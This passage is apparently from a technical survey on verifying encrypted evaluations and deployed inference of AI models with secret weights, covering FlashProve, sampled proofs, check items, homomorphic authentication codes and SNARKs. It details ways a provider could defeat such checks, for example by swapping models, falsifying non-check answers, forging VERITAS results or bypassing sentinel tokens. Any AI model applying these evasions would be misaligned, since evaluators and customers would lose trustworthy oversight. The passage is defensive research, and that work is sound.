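Measuring the gap between f and f̂ works better. If they get different marks on a fraction d of the test items, their scores can differ by at most d. The owner can run f̂ on readable questions without encryption, at roughly ordinary speed, and compare its answers with f's. If the two agree on 300 randomly chosen items, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that d is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This holds only if the 300 items come from the same population as the test. For example, an evaluator could not use public questions about cooking to detect a model that misbehaves on virology.

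Solberg's work gives some idea of how large such gaps are for honest owners. It replaces a model's floating-point arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic and lookup tables. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, the integer version chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. That is a lot of disagreement, but benchmark scores may change much less. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An encrypted model's gap could be larger because it uses polynomials where these versions use tables.

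The owner could also close the gap by giving customers f̂ itself, without the encryption. Solberg does this with the integer model and expects the server to run exactly the function the proof describes. Customers would then get a slightly worse model.

### FlashProve and proofs of ordinary inference

A commitment ties the test to specific weights, but the owner can publish C, pass the test, and then serve customers a different model. To rule this out, the owner would have to prove that customers' answers also come from the weights in C. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) took an early step toward this by using zkSNARKs to show that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated benchmark result.

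Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which does this for a large language model. FlashProve is a zkSNARK that keeps the weights secret from the evaluator. It proves unencrypted inference, so the owner, who runs the model, can read the test items.

With FlashProve, the provider first commits to the weights, then answers requests as usual and proves them later in batches. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only about 17 billion of its parameters. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the prover's work depends on this smaller number. The weights also stream in from ordinary memory, so one graphics processor is enough.

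Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
| Client's one-time download | 6.5 MB |
| Proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
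| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with plain inference | About 72 times overall, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

The speed depends on batching. Razzaq reports 111 tokens per second for batches of 24 requests, each batch taking about 223 seconds, but 17 tokens per second for a single request. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. According to 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), VerInf's proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check, though VerInf ran on a much smaller machine and the two tasks differed.

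Solberg describes several limits of FlashProve. By default, a proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a window of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard than the top choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if someone cuts a reply short, what remains still passes as a shorter reply. Like Sable, it proves an integer version of the model. On two sets of text, that version's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Anthropic ran no benchmarks to measure the effect on scores.

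The software could also contain errors. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and used it to write a slow reference verifier, which agreed with the fast C++ verifier on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and the team doesn't promise that all three match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The prover has no formal checks, although a faulty prover is less dangerous to an evaluator than a faulty verifier, which might accept a false proof.

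Other systems cover more of a reply. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves all the tokens that a model generates. Sable also covers the stopping rule and random sampling, and handles up to 16,384 tokens, but it doesn't hide the weights. Evaluators should redo the arithmetic behind published figures for such systems before relying on them. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, by noze, checks the launch figures for Attestable, another system for proving inference, and finds that a ratio stated as 1,000 works out to 75.

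*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) lists outside evaluators among FlashProve's possible users, since they could confirm that customers get the model they test. For now, the model's owner would have to volunteer to take part. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve.

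### One commitment for the test and the product

Ideally, the owner would publish one commitment, and both the encrypted test and the proofs for customers would refer to it. This looks feasible for the weights themselves, because the parties could take the integers that the product uses, such as Maverick's 4-bit weights, as the official W and use the same integers in the encrypted computation.

The commitment itself is harder to share. FlashProve encodes the weights over a 64-bit prime field, and a proof about ciphertexts may need a different modulus to match the encryption. In that case, the owner would have to publish two commitments and prove that they contain the same integers, because Artemis can't work across two fields. This proof is large, but the owner makes it only once per model.

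FlashProve's commitment can also be used only a limited number of times. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. Lycklama and colleagues explain that the owner then has to replace the commitment to avoid leaking information about the weights. A test with a few thousand items uses very little of this limit, but a popular product could reach it quickly. Each replacement needs a proof that the weights are unchanged, or the owner could use it to switch models.

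The two sets of proofs would still be about different functions, a polynomial one for the test and an integer one for customers. An evaluator could measure this gap by giving up 300 test items, chosen at random and revealed to the owner after the encrypted test. The owner would answer them by ordinary inference, with proofs that refer to the committed weights, and the evaluator would compare these answers with the decrypted ones. Because the items are a random sample of the test, the 1% limit from the earlier calculation applies if all 300 agree. The owner can't prepare for these items because the weights and the encrypted answers are fixed before the items are revealed.

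FlashProve suits this check if the items are multiple-choice questions, because each answer is then a single token, which the default proof covers. At the speeds Razzaq reports, 300 short items would fill 13 batches and occupy one H100 for about 48 minutes. Checking the proofs one after another would take about 85 minutes. Those 300 items would no longer be secret, which may be unacceptable for questions about weapons.

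Proofs on real customers' requests are still necessary. FlashProve has an advantage over SVIP here because it proves facts about tokens that the customer has already received, so a provider can't answer from a cheap model and run the advertised one only for the check. A check is more likely to expose a substitution if it covers more tokens. If a cheaper model picks the same next token as the committed one 90% of the time, a proof about one token has a 10% chance of exposing it. Ten such proofs on separate replies would raise this to 65%.

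But an owner who honestly runs the 16-bit model would fail almost as often, since the integer version disagrees with it at 7 to 9% of positions. If the disagreements were independent, only about a fifth of 20-token replies from the 16-bit model would match the integer version at every token. A strict check is fair only if the owner serves customers with the integer model. A looser standard lets the owner keep using the 16-bit model, but some models that take less compute may also pass.

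### Cheaper ways to check a deployed model

Full proofs take so much computation because they cover every step. The provider can instead commit to a trace, a record of all the intermediate values in a computation, and let the verifier check a few steps at random. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* uses a Merkle tree to commit to the trace. The provider opens entries along random paths from the output back to the input, and the verifier recomputes only those steps. If a fraction σ of the steps is wrong, k random samples all miss the errors with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. For 20 samples, that probability is about one in a million when half the steps are wrong, but 82% when 1% are wrong.

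Opened entries also reveal parts of the model. Song's FlashProve-Next, an independent project despite its name, therefore puts the sampled checks inside a zero-knowledge proof. It compares each sampled step with the product's own floating-point arithmetic and allows for rounding, so an honest owner doesn't need an integer version. A provider who chooses the samples by hashing the trace could keep trying new traces until the samples passed. To guard against 2⁶⁴ such attempts, the system takes 105 samples from each of three pools, which leaves a cheating provider a chance of about 2⁶⁴ · 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹ of passing in any one pool.

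With these default settings, a provider could still replace just under half of the tokens in every reply. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof needs about 6.6 times as much computation. The limit matters less when a provider sends whole requests to another model, because every sampled step in those replies is wrong. If this happens to 30% of requests, checking ten at random has a 97% chance of catching at least one. It isn't clear yet whether the method saves much on large models. The prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce one proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 600 million parameters.

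*TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider store a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values. Someone who has the same model then recomputes the values and compares them, allowing for small differences between machines. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 1,024-token reply needs about 8 kilobytes, compared with FlashProve's 18.78 megabytes. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm, and checking was much faster than the original inference. But as Song points out, the checker needs the weights and the readable text, so the method doesn't work when the owner is hiding the weights from the evaluator.

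Repeating the whole computation and comparing every bit has the same requirement. Rounding also complicates the comparison, because the order of operations can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100 million before adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors change the order of such sums depending on how many requests they handle at once, and a tiny difference can change a token and then everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models give varying answers even when the user sets them to always take the most likely token.

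| Check | Does the checker need the weights? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | No | High cost; proves an integer version of the model |
| Sampled checks in FlashProve-Next | No | Allows errors below a set limit |
| *TOPLOC* | Yes | Allows small numerical differences |
| Bit-for-bit repetition | Yes | Ordinary inference rarely repeats exactly |

Rerunning the computation is a better check on the encrypted test than on the deployed model. In BGV, BFV and CKKS, ciphertext operations use integer arithmetic, so two machines with the same encoded weights, ciphertexts and program should produce identical results. CKKS is approximate only in what the ciphertext decrypts to. If the owner trusts an inspector with the weights and the random numbers from the masking step, the inspector can recompute a random sample of the encrypted answers and compare them bit for bit. The inspector can't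 read the questions without the evaluator's key.

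## Cheap checks: hidden known answers and authentication codes

If the owner won't let even an inspector rerun the encrypted test, the check that takes the least computation is for the evaluator to mix in items whose correct output it already knows. The ciphertexts all look alike, so the owner can't pick out these check items. If one comes back wrong, the evaluator rejects the whole test.

### How many check items a test needs

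Suppose the owner falsifies a fraction f of the answers without knowing which items are checks. As with random checks of a trace, k check items all miss the cheating with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so the evaluator catches the owner with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If the owner falsifies a tenth of the answers, 30 check items catch this with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the owner falsifies only 1%, the evaluator needs 299 check items for a 95% chance of catching it. The number of check items needed hardly depends on the length of the test, so the method suits long tests best.

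Only answers that differ from the agreed model's count toward f. If the owner runs a substitute on 30% of the items, and the substitute gives the same answer as the agreed model 80% of the time, f is 0.06 and the evaluator has an 84% chance of catching the owner with 30 check items. The evaluator can improve those odds by comparing all the scores the model gives to possible next tokens (its logits), because two models rarely agree on those. Then f is close to 0.3, and the evaluator is almost certain to detect the substitute with 30 check items.

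The main difficulty is getting the reference outputs, because they have to come from the agreed model, including its mistakes, and the evaluator doesn't have the model's weights. The owner could answer the check items without encryption beforehand, but an owner who uses the weights (1, 1) both then and in the encrypted test will pass every check. To rule this out, the evaluator would need the owner to prove that the reference outputs come from the committed weights, using a system like FlashProve adapted to the polynomial version of the model. Even with that proof, the owner would have seen the check items.

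### What goes wrong if the owner knows the check items

In 2024, Albrecht, Davidson and colleagues published a scheme for a similar problem, in which a server applies a scrambling function with a secret key to a client's encrypted inputs. The client can't compute reference outputs without the key, so the server publishes some inputs and outputs with zero-knowledge proofs that the outputs are correct. The client encrypts 10 of these published inputs and 11 copies of each of its own 105 inputs, then shuffles all 1,165 ciphertexts before sending them. It accepts the results if the known outputs are right and the copies agree. The designers estimate that a cheating server has about a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance of success.

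*Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (Cheon and Jang, 2025) showed that the chance of a cheating server escaping detection is really about 1 in 2¹⁰, or one in a thousand. The designers' estimate covered servers that choose which ciphertexts to alter by position, which would have to find all 11 copies of an input. In the paper's attack, the server chooses by content instead. It takes one bit of each encrypted input and adds it to the output without decrypting anything. This changes the output wherever the bit is 1, so all 11 copies change together. The server escapes if the bit is 0 in all 10 known inputs, which is the formula above with f = 1/2 and k = 10. Sending more copies doesn't help, but hiding 80 known inputs restores the intended security.

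A server that could run longer computations could compare each encrypted input with the published ones and falsify only the results for the others, without having to guess. The scheme prevents this by withholding a key, which limits the server to a single round of bootstrapping. But an owner who can run a language model under encryption can also run this comparison.

The check items in an encrypted evaluation therefore have to be kept secret from the owner, and someone else with access to the weights has to compute the reference outputs. The check items also have to resemble the real items. If their topics differ, the owner can compute an encrypted label for each item's topic and use it to falsify only the answers to the real items.

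### Check tokens inside each prompt

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, put the checks inside each prompt, so that every query carries its own. They assume that the weights are public and that the provider can't read the prompt. Their first protocol works as follows:

1. A trusted party runs the model on many random sequences of three tokens and publishes the logits.
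2. The user picks one sequence at random and inserts its tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the prompt.
3. The user adjusts the attention mask, a table of which tokens can influence which, so that the sentinels and the prompt's own tokens have no effect on each other.
4. The provider runs the model on the encrypted prompt and mask, and returns the logits for every position.
5. The user decrypts them and compares the sentinels' logits with the published ones.

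The provider processes only three extra tokens, about 2% more for a 128-token prompt. For a 100-token prompt, the chance of guessing all three of their positions is 1 in 176,851.

The comparison is very sensitive. Pal and colleagues added up the absolute differences between two sets of logits for 50,000 sequences per model. When they ran the same model with different batch sizes, the total was never above 10.9. An 8-bit copy differed from the original by at least 3,499, and a model fine-tuned for a single step differed by at least 471. They suggest a threshold of 15 to 20. By contrast, the text classifiers of Cai and colleagues couldn't tell compressed copies from originals. The logit measurements come from ordinary inference, though. An encrypted model's polynomials and rounding would also shift the logits, so an evaluator would need reference logits from the polynomial version and a new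 threshold.

The protocol's main weakness is that a provider can skip some tokens. A provider that leaves out one token at random from a prompt of 100 tokens and three sentinels will avoid the sentinels 97% of the time. Pal and colleagues therefore advise against using this protocol alone with methods that reveal each token's position to the provider, such as multiparty computation. The same warning seems to apply to CKKS, since the owner can't run the model without knowing how the evaluator packed the tokens.

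Their second protocol also marks the prompt's own tokens:

1. The user picks one of 100 noise patterns, and a small trained layer blends it into the numbers that represent each token.
2. The user adds sentinels as before, without noise, and encrypts everything.
3. The provider returns the final hidden states, which are the internal values that the model turns into logits.
4. The user computes the sentinels' logits and compares them with the published ones.
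5. A second small layer guesses the noise pattern from the hidden state at every other position. The user accepts only if all the guesses are right.

A provider who makes up a hidden state has at most a 1% chance of matching the pattern. On Llama-3.2-1B, the guesses were right about 99% of the time, and the noise didn't make the model's predictions worse. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reject honest work and accept dishonest work. If wrong guesses were independent, an honest provider would fail on 72% of 128-token prompts. The training worked best when every token in a prompt had the same pattern. Pal and colleagues believe this doesn't weaken the protocol, but a provider could apparently skip a token and return a copy of its neighbor's encrypted hidden state, which would have the right pattern.

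The second protocol, run with a two-party computation system called SIGMA, took 22 seconds for one token from Llama-2-7B, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system for proving inference. FlashProve is now much faster than zkLLM. FHE would be much slower than SIGMA. Pal and colleagues cite an FHE system that needs about 10 minutes to run 128 tokens through a model with 110 million parameters. The check is attractive for an encrypted evaluation because the two sides are using encryption anyway, and the check adds only a few tokens.

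Secret weights make both protocols harder to use. Someone with access to the weights has to prepare the reference logits without showing the owner the sequences. In the second protocol, the evaluator also needs the model's final layer to turn hidden states into logits.

### Authentication codes that survive computation

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the key can check that the message hasn't changed, and nobody without it can make a valid tag for a new message. With a homomorphic MAC, a server can also combine the tags on several inputs into a valid tag on the result of a computation. Viand and colleagues describe three ways to combine such codes with FHE:

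- **Encrypt-and-MAC:** The client encrypts the message and separately computes a tag from it. The server sees the tag, so it must not reveal anything about the message. The tag must also support every operation that the encryption supports.
- **Encrypt-then-MAC:** The client encrypts the message and computes a tag from the ciphertext. The tag no longer has to hide anything, but it has to keep up with every change to the ciphertext, including maintenance operations. A 2014 scheme of this kind by Fiore, Gennaro and Pastro allows only one multiplication in a row.
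- **MAC-then-encrypt:** The client adds the tag to the message and encrypts both. Maintenance operations don't change the message, so the tag doesn't have to account for them.

Authentication codes have been developed furthest. In 2013, Gennaro and Wichs published a scheme that works for any computation, but checking a result takes as much work as computing it. Catalano and Fiore published a scheme the same year that allows faster checking but handles only computations of limited depth.

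In *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* (2022), Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues developed both ideas into a software library called VERITAS, which they later presented in *VERITAS* (2024). The library supports all BFV and BGV operations, but it doesn't cover CKKS, the usual choice for language models.

### The two encodings in VERITAS

In VERITAS's replication encoding, one ciphertext holds many numbers in separate slots. The client secretly chooses half the slots to hold copies of the message and fills the rest with random values whose results it has already computed.

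For example, suppose the server has to compute x² + 1 for the message 3. The client puts the check values 5 and 8 in the first and last of four slots:

(5, 3, 3, 8) → (26, 10, 10, 65).

After decrypting, the client checks that the first slot holds 26, the last holds 65, and the middle two agree. If so, it accepts 10 as the answer. To change the answer undetected by guessing, the server would have to pick exactly the two middle slots. With 64 slots, it would have to pick the right 32, a chance of about 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁸.

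The polynomial encoding takes up less space. The client picks a secret number α and a random check value v, and encrypts the coefficients of the straight line that equals the message at Y = 0 and v at Y = α. With arithmetic modulo 17, a message of 3, α = 2 and v = 7, the line is 3 + 2Y. The server squares it and adds 1:

(3 + 2Y)² + 1 = 10 + 12Y + 4Y².

This gives the answer, 10, at Y = 0. At Y = 2 it gives 50, or 16 modulo 17, which matches 7² + 1. A server that doesn't know α can't easily change the first value without changing the second.

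Each multiplication makes the polynomial longer. In a test of encrypted search with seven multiplications in a row, the server's time rose from 30 seconds to 2,500. Chatel and colleagues cut this to 120 seconds with re-quadratization, in which the client helps shorten the polynomial along the way. However, Cheon and Jang point out that the client then has to do about as much arithmetic as if it ran the computation itself without encryption. The replication encoding took 1,500 seconds on the same task, but it added almost nothing to the server's 13 seconds on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, because the ciphertexts had unused slots.

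### Forging a result without learning the secret

Cheon and Jang showed that a server can cheat without learning the secret slots or the number α, contrary to Chatel and colleagues' argument that hiding these secrets with encryption prevents cheating. If the scheme is fully homomorphic, Cheon and Jang's attack succeeds against both encodings with probability 1 and in linear time.

Against the replication encoding, the server first copies one slot's value into all the slots and compares it with the original contents. With a prime modulus t, it can do this by computing 1 − (x − y)ᵗ⁻¹, which is 1 if x and y are equal and 0 if they aren't. For t = 65,537, this takes 16 squarings. In the example above, starting from the second slot gives an encryption of (0, 1, 1, 0), which marks the copies of the message. The server can now combine the honest results with a false one:

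(26, 10, 10, 65)·(1, 0, 0, 1) + (8, 8, 8, 8)·(0, 1, 1, 0) = (26, 8, 8, 65).

The client finds 26, 65 and two matching copies, and accepts 8.

If the server starts from a check slot, only that slot matches. The server can add up the marks and turn this pattern into zeros under encryption, which leaves the honest result in place, so the failed attempt goes unnoticed. If the server tries one more than half of the slots, it is certain to hit a copy of the message. With 64 slots, this took 247 seconds on one processor thread. Trying four slots took 30 seconds and worked in 93.4% of 1,000 runs.

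The attack on the polynomial encoding uses the fact that Yᵗ⁻¹ is 0 at Y = 0 and 1 everywhere else. If F(Y) is the honest result, the server returns

8 + (F(Y) − 8)·Yᵗ⁻¹.

This equals 8 at Y = 0, where the client reads the answer. At Y = α it equals F(α) for any α, so the check passes. The server needs re-quadratization to compute such a high power.

Cheon and Jang also considered repairs to the schemes, such as encrypting each copy and check value under a different key so that the server cannot compare them. The server can still pick a random set of possible values and falsify every slot whose value falls in it. With 64 slots, this works about 1% of the time, has no effect 35% of the time, and gets the server caught 64% of the time. A 1% chance of successful cheating is far from the usual cryptographic standard, but it may be low enough for an evaluation, where an owner has to falsify many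 answers to change the score.

| Scheme | What a cheating server can do |
|---|---|
| Replication encoding, one key | Forge any result |
| Replication encoding, a separate key for each slot | Forge a result about 1% of the time with 64 slots, at a high risk of exposure |
| Polynomial encoding with re-quadratization | Forge any result, but the client can notice the extra requests for help if it knows how many to expect |
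| Polynomial encoding without re-quadratization | This attack isn't practical, but the encoding suits only computations with few multiplications in a row |
| Albrecht and colleagues' scheme with 80 known inputs | Forge a result with a chance of about 1 in 2⁸⁰, if the server can bootstrap only once |

Withholding the rotation key that lets the server compare neighboring slots would also block the attack on the replication encoding, but bootstrapping needs the same key. Limiting the number of multiplications may help, but the attack on Albrecht and colleagues' scheme shows that a server can cheat with even a very short computation.

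The same method seems to defeat the sentinels of Pal and colleagues when the provider uses FHE. The provider receives the attention mask encrypted. Unless the last token is a sentinel, the mask's last row has a 1 for each of the prompt's own tokens and a 0 for each sentinel. The provider can use this row to return genuine outputs for the sentinels and another model's outputs for everything else. The noise patterns don't prevent this if the provider knows the layer that predicts them. On Llama-3.2-1B, that layer depends on at most 100 directions in a space of 2,048, so the provider can change the hidden states along the other directions. The provider has to run both models, so this doesn't save money, but an owner who wants a particular test score may be willing to pay for it.

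### The blind hash

*vFHE* (Lou, Santriaji and colleagues, 2023) proposed a code for matrix multiplication that takes less computation. The client multiplies each row of its data by a secret number, adds up the results to get a checksum row, and encrypts this row along with the data. The server multiplies all the rows by its weight matrix. The client then decrypts the results, multiplies each data row's result by the same secret number as before, and checks that the sum matches the checksum row's result. In a test, the server's time rose from 2,078 to 2,124 milliseconds, or about 2%.

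Lou and colleagues argue that a server that doesn't know the secret numbers can't change the results and the checksum consistently. But it can do so simply by using other weights. Take the items (3, 4) and (1, 0) with the secret numbers 2 and 3, so that the checksum row is 2·(3, 4) + 3·(1, 0) = (9, 8). Leaving out the "+ 1" in the toy model's formula:

| Weights | Scores | Checksum's result | Total from the scores |
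|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 26 and 2 | 9·2 + 8·5 = 58 | 2·26 + 3·2 = 58 |
| (1, 1) | 7 and 1 | 9·1 + 8·1 = 17 | 2·7 + 3·1 = 17 |

Both pass, because h(AB′) = (hA)B′ for any matrix B′, where A is the data and h is the row of secret numbers. The check therefore can't show which weights the server used, and even a matrix of zeros passes. The blind hash can detect random hardware errors, but not model substitution.

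The checksum also fails after a nonlinear step. If an honest server squares its results, the squared checksum is 58² = 3,364, but the weighted total of the squared scores is 2·26² + 3·2² = 1,364.

*DataSeal* (2024), a later system from the same group, also adds a few checksum rows to encrypted matrices. Cheon and Jang list it among the schemes that rely on secrecy for integrity, but they don't attack it.

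### Why these codes don't cover the owner's weights

Even an unforgeable authentication code would leave a gap in a model evaluation. Viand and colleagues note that only the client can make valid tags for new data, because only the client has the key. The evaluator, as the client, can tag the test items but not the weights, which it has never seen.

In VERITAS's experiment with handwritten digits, a separate model provider encodes and encrypts the weights before sending them to the server. In an evaluation, the model's owner is both the provider and the server. The owner could forge results if the evaluator gave it the secrets needed to encode the weights, but would have to reveal the weights if the evaluator encoded them instead. A third party could encode the weights, but both sides would have to trust that party with their secrets.

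The owner could also apply untagged weights to the evaluator's tagged items. With the replication encoding, the check slots would then hold the model's outputs for the check values, which the evaluator can't compute in advance without the weights. The evaluator could then check only that the copies of the message agree, and they also agree when the owner uses (1, 1). A SNARK avoids this problem because the owner can make the proof without knowing the evaluator's secrets, and the proof can refer to the committed weights.

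## Proving the computation on ciphertexts with a SNARK

The most direct way to prove that an encrypted evaluation was run correctly is to treat the ciphertexts as ordinary numbers. The owner runs the model on the encrypted item, keeps every intermediate ciphertext, and proves that each one follows from earlier ones by the agreed operation, using the committed weights. The owner doesn't need the decryption key, because the proof is about arithmetic on the ciphertexts, not the messages inside them. The evaluator checks the proof before decrypting anything, though a valid proof doesn't remove every risk of decrypting.

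### From one multiplication to a list of constraints

Before a SNARK can cover a computation, someone has to write the computation as equations. A common format is the rank-1 constraint system (R1CS), in which every equation, or constraint, has the form

(sum) · (sum) = (sum).

Each sum adds values from the computation, each multiplied by a fixed number. Multiplying two of these values takes one constraint, but additions need no extra constraints because they fit inside the sums.

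Suppose the model has to multiply the two halves of the test item (3, 4). The earlier toy scheme would lose the message, so this example follows BGV and puts the message in the lowest digits. The secret is still s = 7, but arithmetic now wraps around at 1009, and a ciphertext is a pair (a, b) with

b = a·s + 20e + m (mod 1009).

The evaluator encrypts both halves:

- for m = 3, with a = 100 and e = 1: b = 700 + 20 + 3 = 723
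- for m = 4, with a = 50 and e = −1: b = 350 − 20 + 4 = 334

The owner computes the three parts of the product:

- b₁b₂ = 723·334 = 241,482, which wraps around to 331
- a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ = 33,400 + 36,150 = 69,550, which wraps around to 938
- a₁a₂ = 100·50 = 5,000, which wraps around to 964

The evaluator would decrypt this as 331 − 938·7 + 964·7² = 41,001, which is −368 modulo 1009. Dividing −368 by 20 leaves a remainder of 12, which is the correct product.

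The four multiplications take four constraints. Wrapping around at 1009 takes far more, because a SNARK has its own modulus, a prime p. Let p be 2³¹ − 1 here. To show that 241,482 wraps around to 331, the owner supplies the quotient 239, and the proof includes the equation

241,482 = 1009·239 + 331.

But the SNARK checks this equation only modulo p. The quotient 512,927,453 and the remainder 332 also satisfy it, because 1009·512,927,453 + 332 is 241p more than 241,482. An owner who used 332 instead of 331 would change the decrypted product from 12 to 13.

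The owner therefore also has to prove that the quotient and the remainder are small. One way is to write both in binary and add the constraint x·x = x for each bit x, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. These range checks soon outnumber the multiplications. In a realistic BGV ciphertext, each polynomial has 8,192 coefficients, and the software might store each coefficient as three numbers of about 46 bits. Multiplying two such ciphertexts takes about 98,000 products and 74,000 reductions. At one constraint per bit, the range checks for those reductions need nearly 7 million constraints.

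### Two kinds of arithmetic

That estimate already assumes efficient software. Multiplying two polynomials with 8,192 coefficients directly would take 67 million products. FHE software avoids this with the number-theoretic transform (NTT), which replaces a polynomial's coefficients with its values at fixed points, so that two polynomials can be multiplied value by value. The software also uses a residue number system (RNS), which splits a large modulus into smaller primes and stores each number as its remainders modulo those primes. With the modulus 1,189 = 29·41, for example, 331 becomes the pair (12, 3).

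An FHE scheme works with long polynomials and several moduli, while most SNARKs work with single numbers modulo one prime of about 254 bits. Using the same modulus for both would avoid the range checks, but Viand and colleagues explain why this rarely works well. SNARKs based on elliptic curves need a large prime to be secure, but a larger FHE modulus weakens the encryption unless the polynomials get longer too. Modulus switching also changes the FHE modulus partway through the computation, while the SNARK's prime stays the same.

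Their alternative is to emulate the FHE modulus inside the larger field, as in the example above, but to reduce less often. Reducing once at the end gives the same answer as reducing after every step, provided that no number outgrows the SNARK's field in the meantime. They put the number of multiplications between reductions at

⌊log₂ p / log₂ q⌋ = ⌊254 / 60⌋ = 4

for a 60-bit modulus q, which saves three reductions out of four. Splitting q into two 30-bit primes saves more. The owner then has to do every multiplication twice, but can do eight in a row on each part before reducing. The total number of reductions stays the same, and each involves half as many bits, so the saving is eightfold.

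This formula gives how many numbers are multiplied together, which is one more than the number of multiplications. The product of four 60-bit numbers takes three multiplications and has at most 240 bits. Multiplying by a fifth number could bring the product to 300 bits and make it wrap around. If we count multiplications instead, the savings are threefold and sevenfold. They shrink further because a larger product leaves a larger quotient, which needs a longer range check.

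### Rounding, key switching and bootstrapping

Maintenance operations are harder to prove than multiplications because they depend on the size of a number, and size has no simple meaning in modular arithmetic. Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues, in *Verifiable FHE via Lattice-based SNARKs* (2024), describe how this affects modulus switching. Suppose a BGV coefficient is 331, stored as (12, 3) modulo 29 and 41, and the owner wants to drop the 41. The message depends on the remainder modulo 20, so the owner adds a multiple of 20 that makes the number divisible by 41:

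(331 + 120) / 41 = 11.

The result is much smaller and still has the remainder 11 modulo 20. The owner needs the 3 from the part modulo 41 to find the 120, which then has to be used in the part modulo 29. Additions and multiplications never mix the parts, so an owner could prove them separately for each prime, but modulus switching requires linking those proofs.

Relinearization needs range checks for another reason. In the example product, the owner must multiply the third part, 964, by an encrypted copy of s². Doing this directly would multiply that copy's noise by 964. FHE software therefore splits the number into digits, say 9, 6 and 4, and multiplies them by encrypted copies of 100s², 10s² and s². The noise then grows by a factor of at most 9 + 6 + 4 = 19. The proof has to show that the digits represent 964 and that each is below 10. Without the second check, an owner could use the "digits"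 0, 0 and 964, which also represent 964 but can ruin the decryption. Relinearization is one case of key switching, which converts a ciphertext so that a different key decrypts it. Rotating the values packed in a ciphertext also requires key switching, so a matrix multiplication may involve many key switches.

Bootstrapping combines long sequences of these operations, and a language model under CKKS needs it repeatedly. The masking step adds more work because the owner has to prove that the ciphertexts added as masks encrypt zero.

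### What the proofs took in 2023

Viand and colleagues measured the direct method with four existing proof systems, using BGV with 8,192-coefficient polynomials and a 137-bit modulus. In their most demanding circuit, the client sends an encrypted x, and the server subtracts a secret w, squares the result, switches the modulus and masks the output. The circuit has no relinearization or bootstrapping. The server took 0.014 seconds to run it without a proof.

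| Proof system | Setup | Proving | Proving time compared with plain FHE | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rinocchio | 57 s | 443 s | About 32,000 times | 0.18 s |
| Groth16 | 642 s | 634 s | About 45,000 times | 0.002 s |
| Aurora | None | 5,028 s (84 minutes) | About 360,000 times | 106 s |
| Bulletproofs | None | 8,698 s (145 minutes) | About 620,000 times | 576 s |

Attested hardware took 1.26 seconds for the same circuit. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show the size of the problem later designs set out to solve. One ciphertext can hold up to 8,192 numbers, and if all of them are in use, Groth16 needs about 0.08 seconds per number.

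Groth16 needs a trusted setup for each circuit, and anyone who knows the secret used in the setup can forge proofs. In an encrypted evaluation, the owner and the evaluator can run the setup together so that neither learns the secret. They can then use the same setup for every item in the test.

Hiding the server's inputs can take more work than proving the multiplication. Rinocchio took 0.32 seconds to prove a bare multiplication of two ciphertexts from the client, but 305 seconds to prove a circuit that computed x·v + w with secret v and w, the same kind of formula as the toy model's. The second circuit never multiplies two ciphertexts, but its proof has to cover the masking and the checks on the secret inputs.

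### Proof systems that work with polynomials

Other researchers have tried to avoid emulation by designing proofs for the polynomials themselves. In 2020, Fiore, Nitulescu and Pointcheval published the first SNARK made for FHE. It replaces each ciphertext polynomial with a short homomorphic hash, so that adding or multiplying hashes gives the hash of the sum or product. A polynomial's value at a random point can serve as such a hash. For instance, (2 + 3X)(1 + X) = 2 + 5X + 3X², and at X = 10 both sides equal 352. The verifier can then compare a few numbers instead of thousands of coefficients. But the method suits only BV, an early scheme with no maintenance operations.

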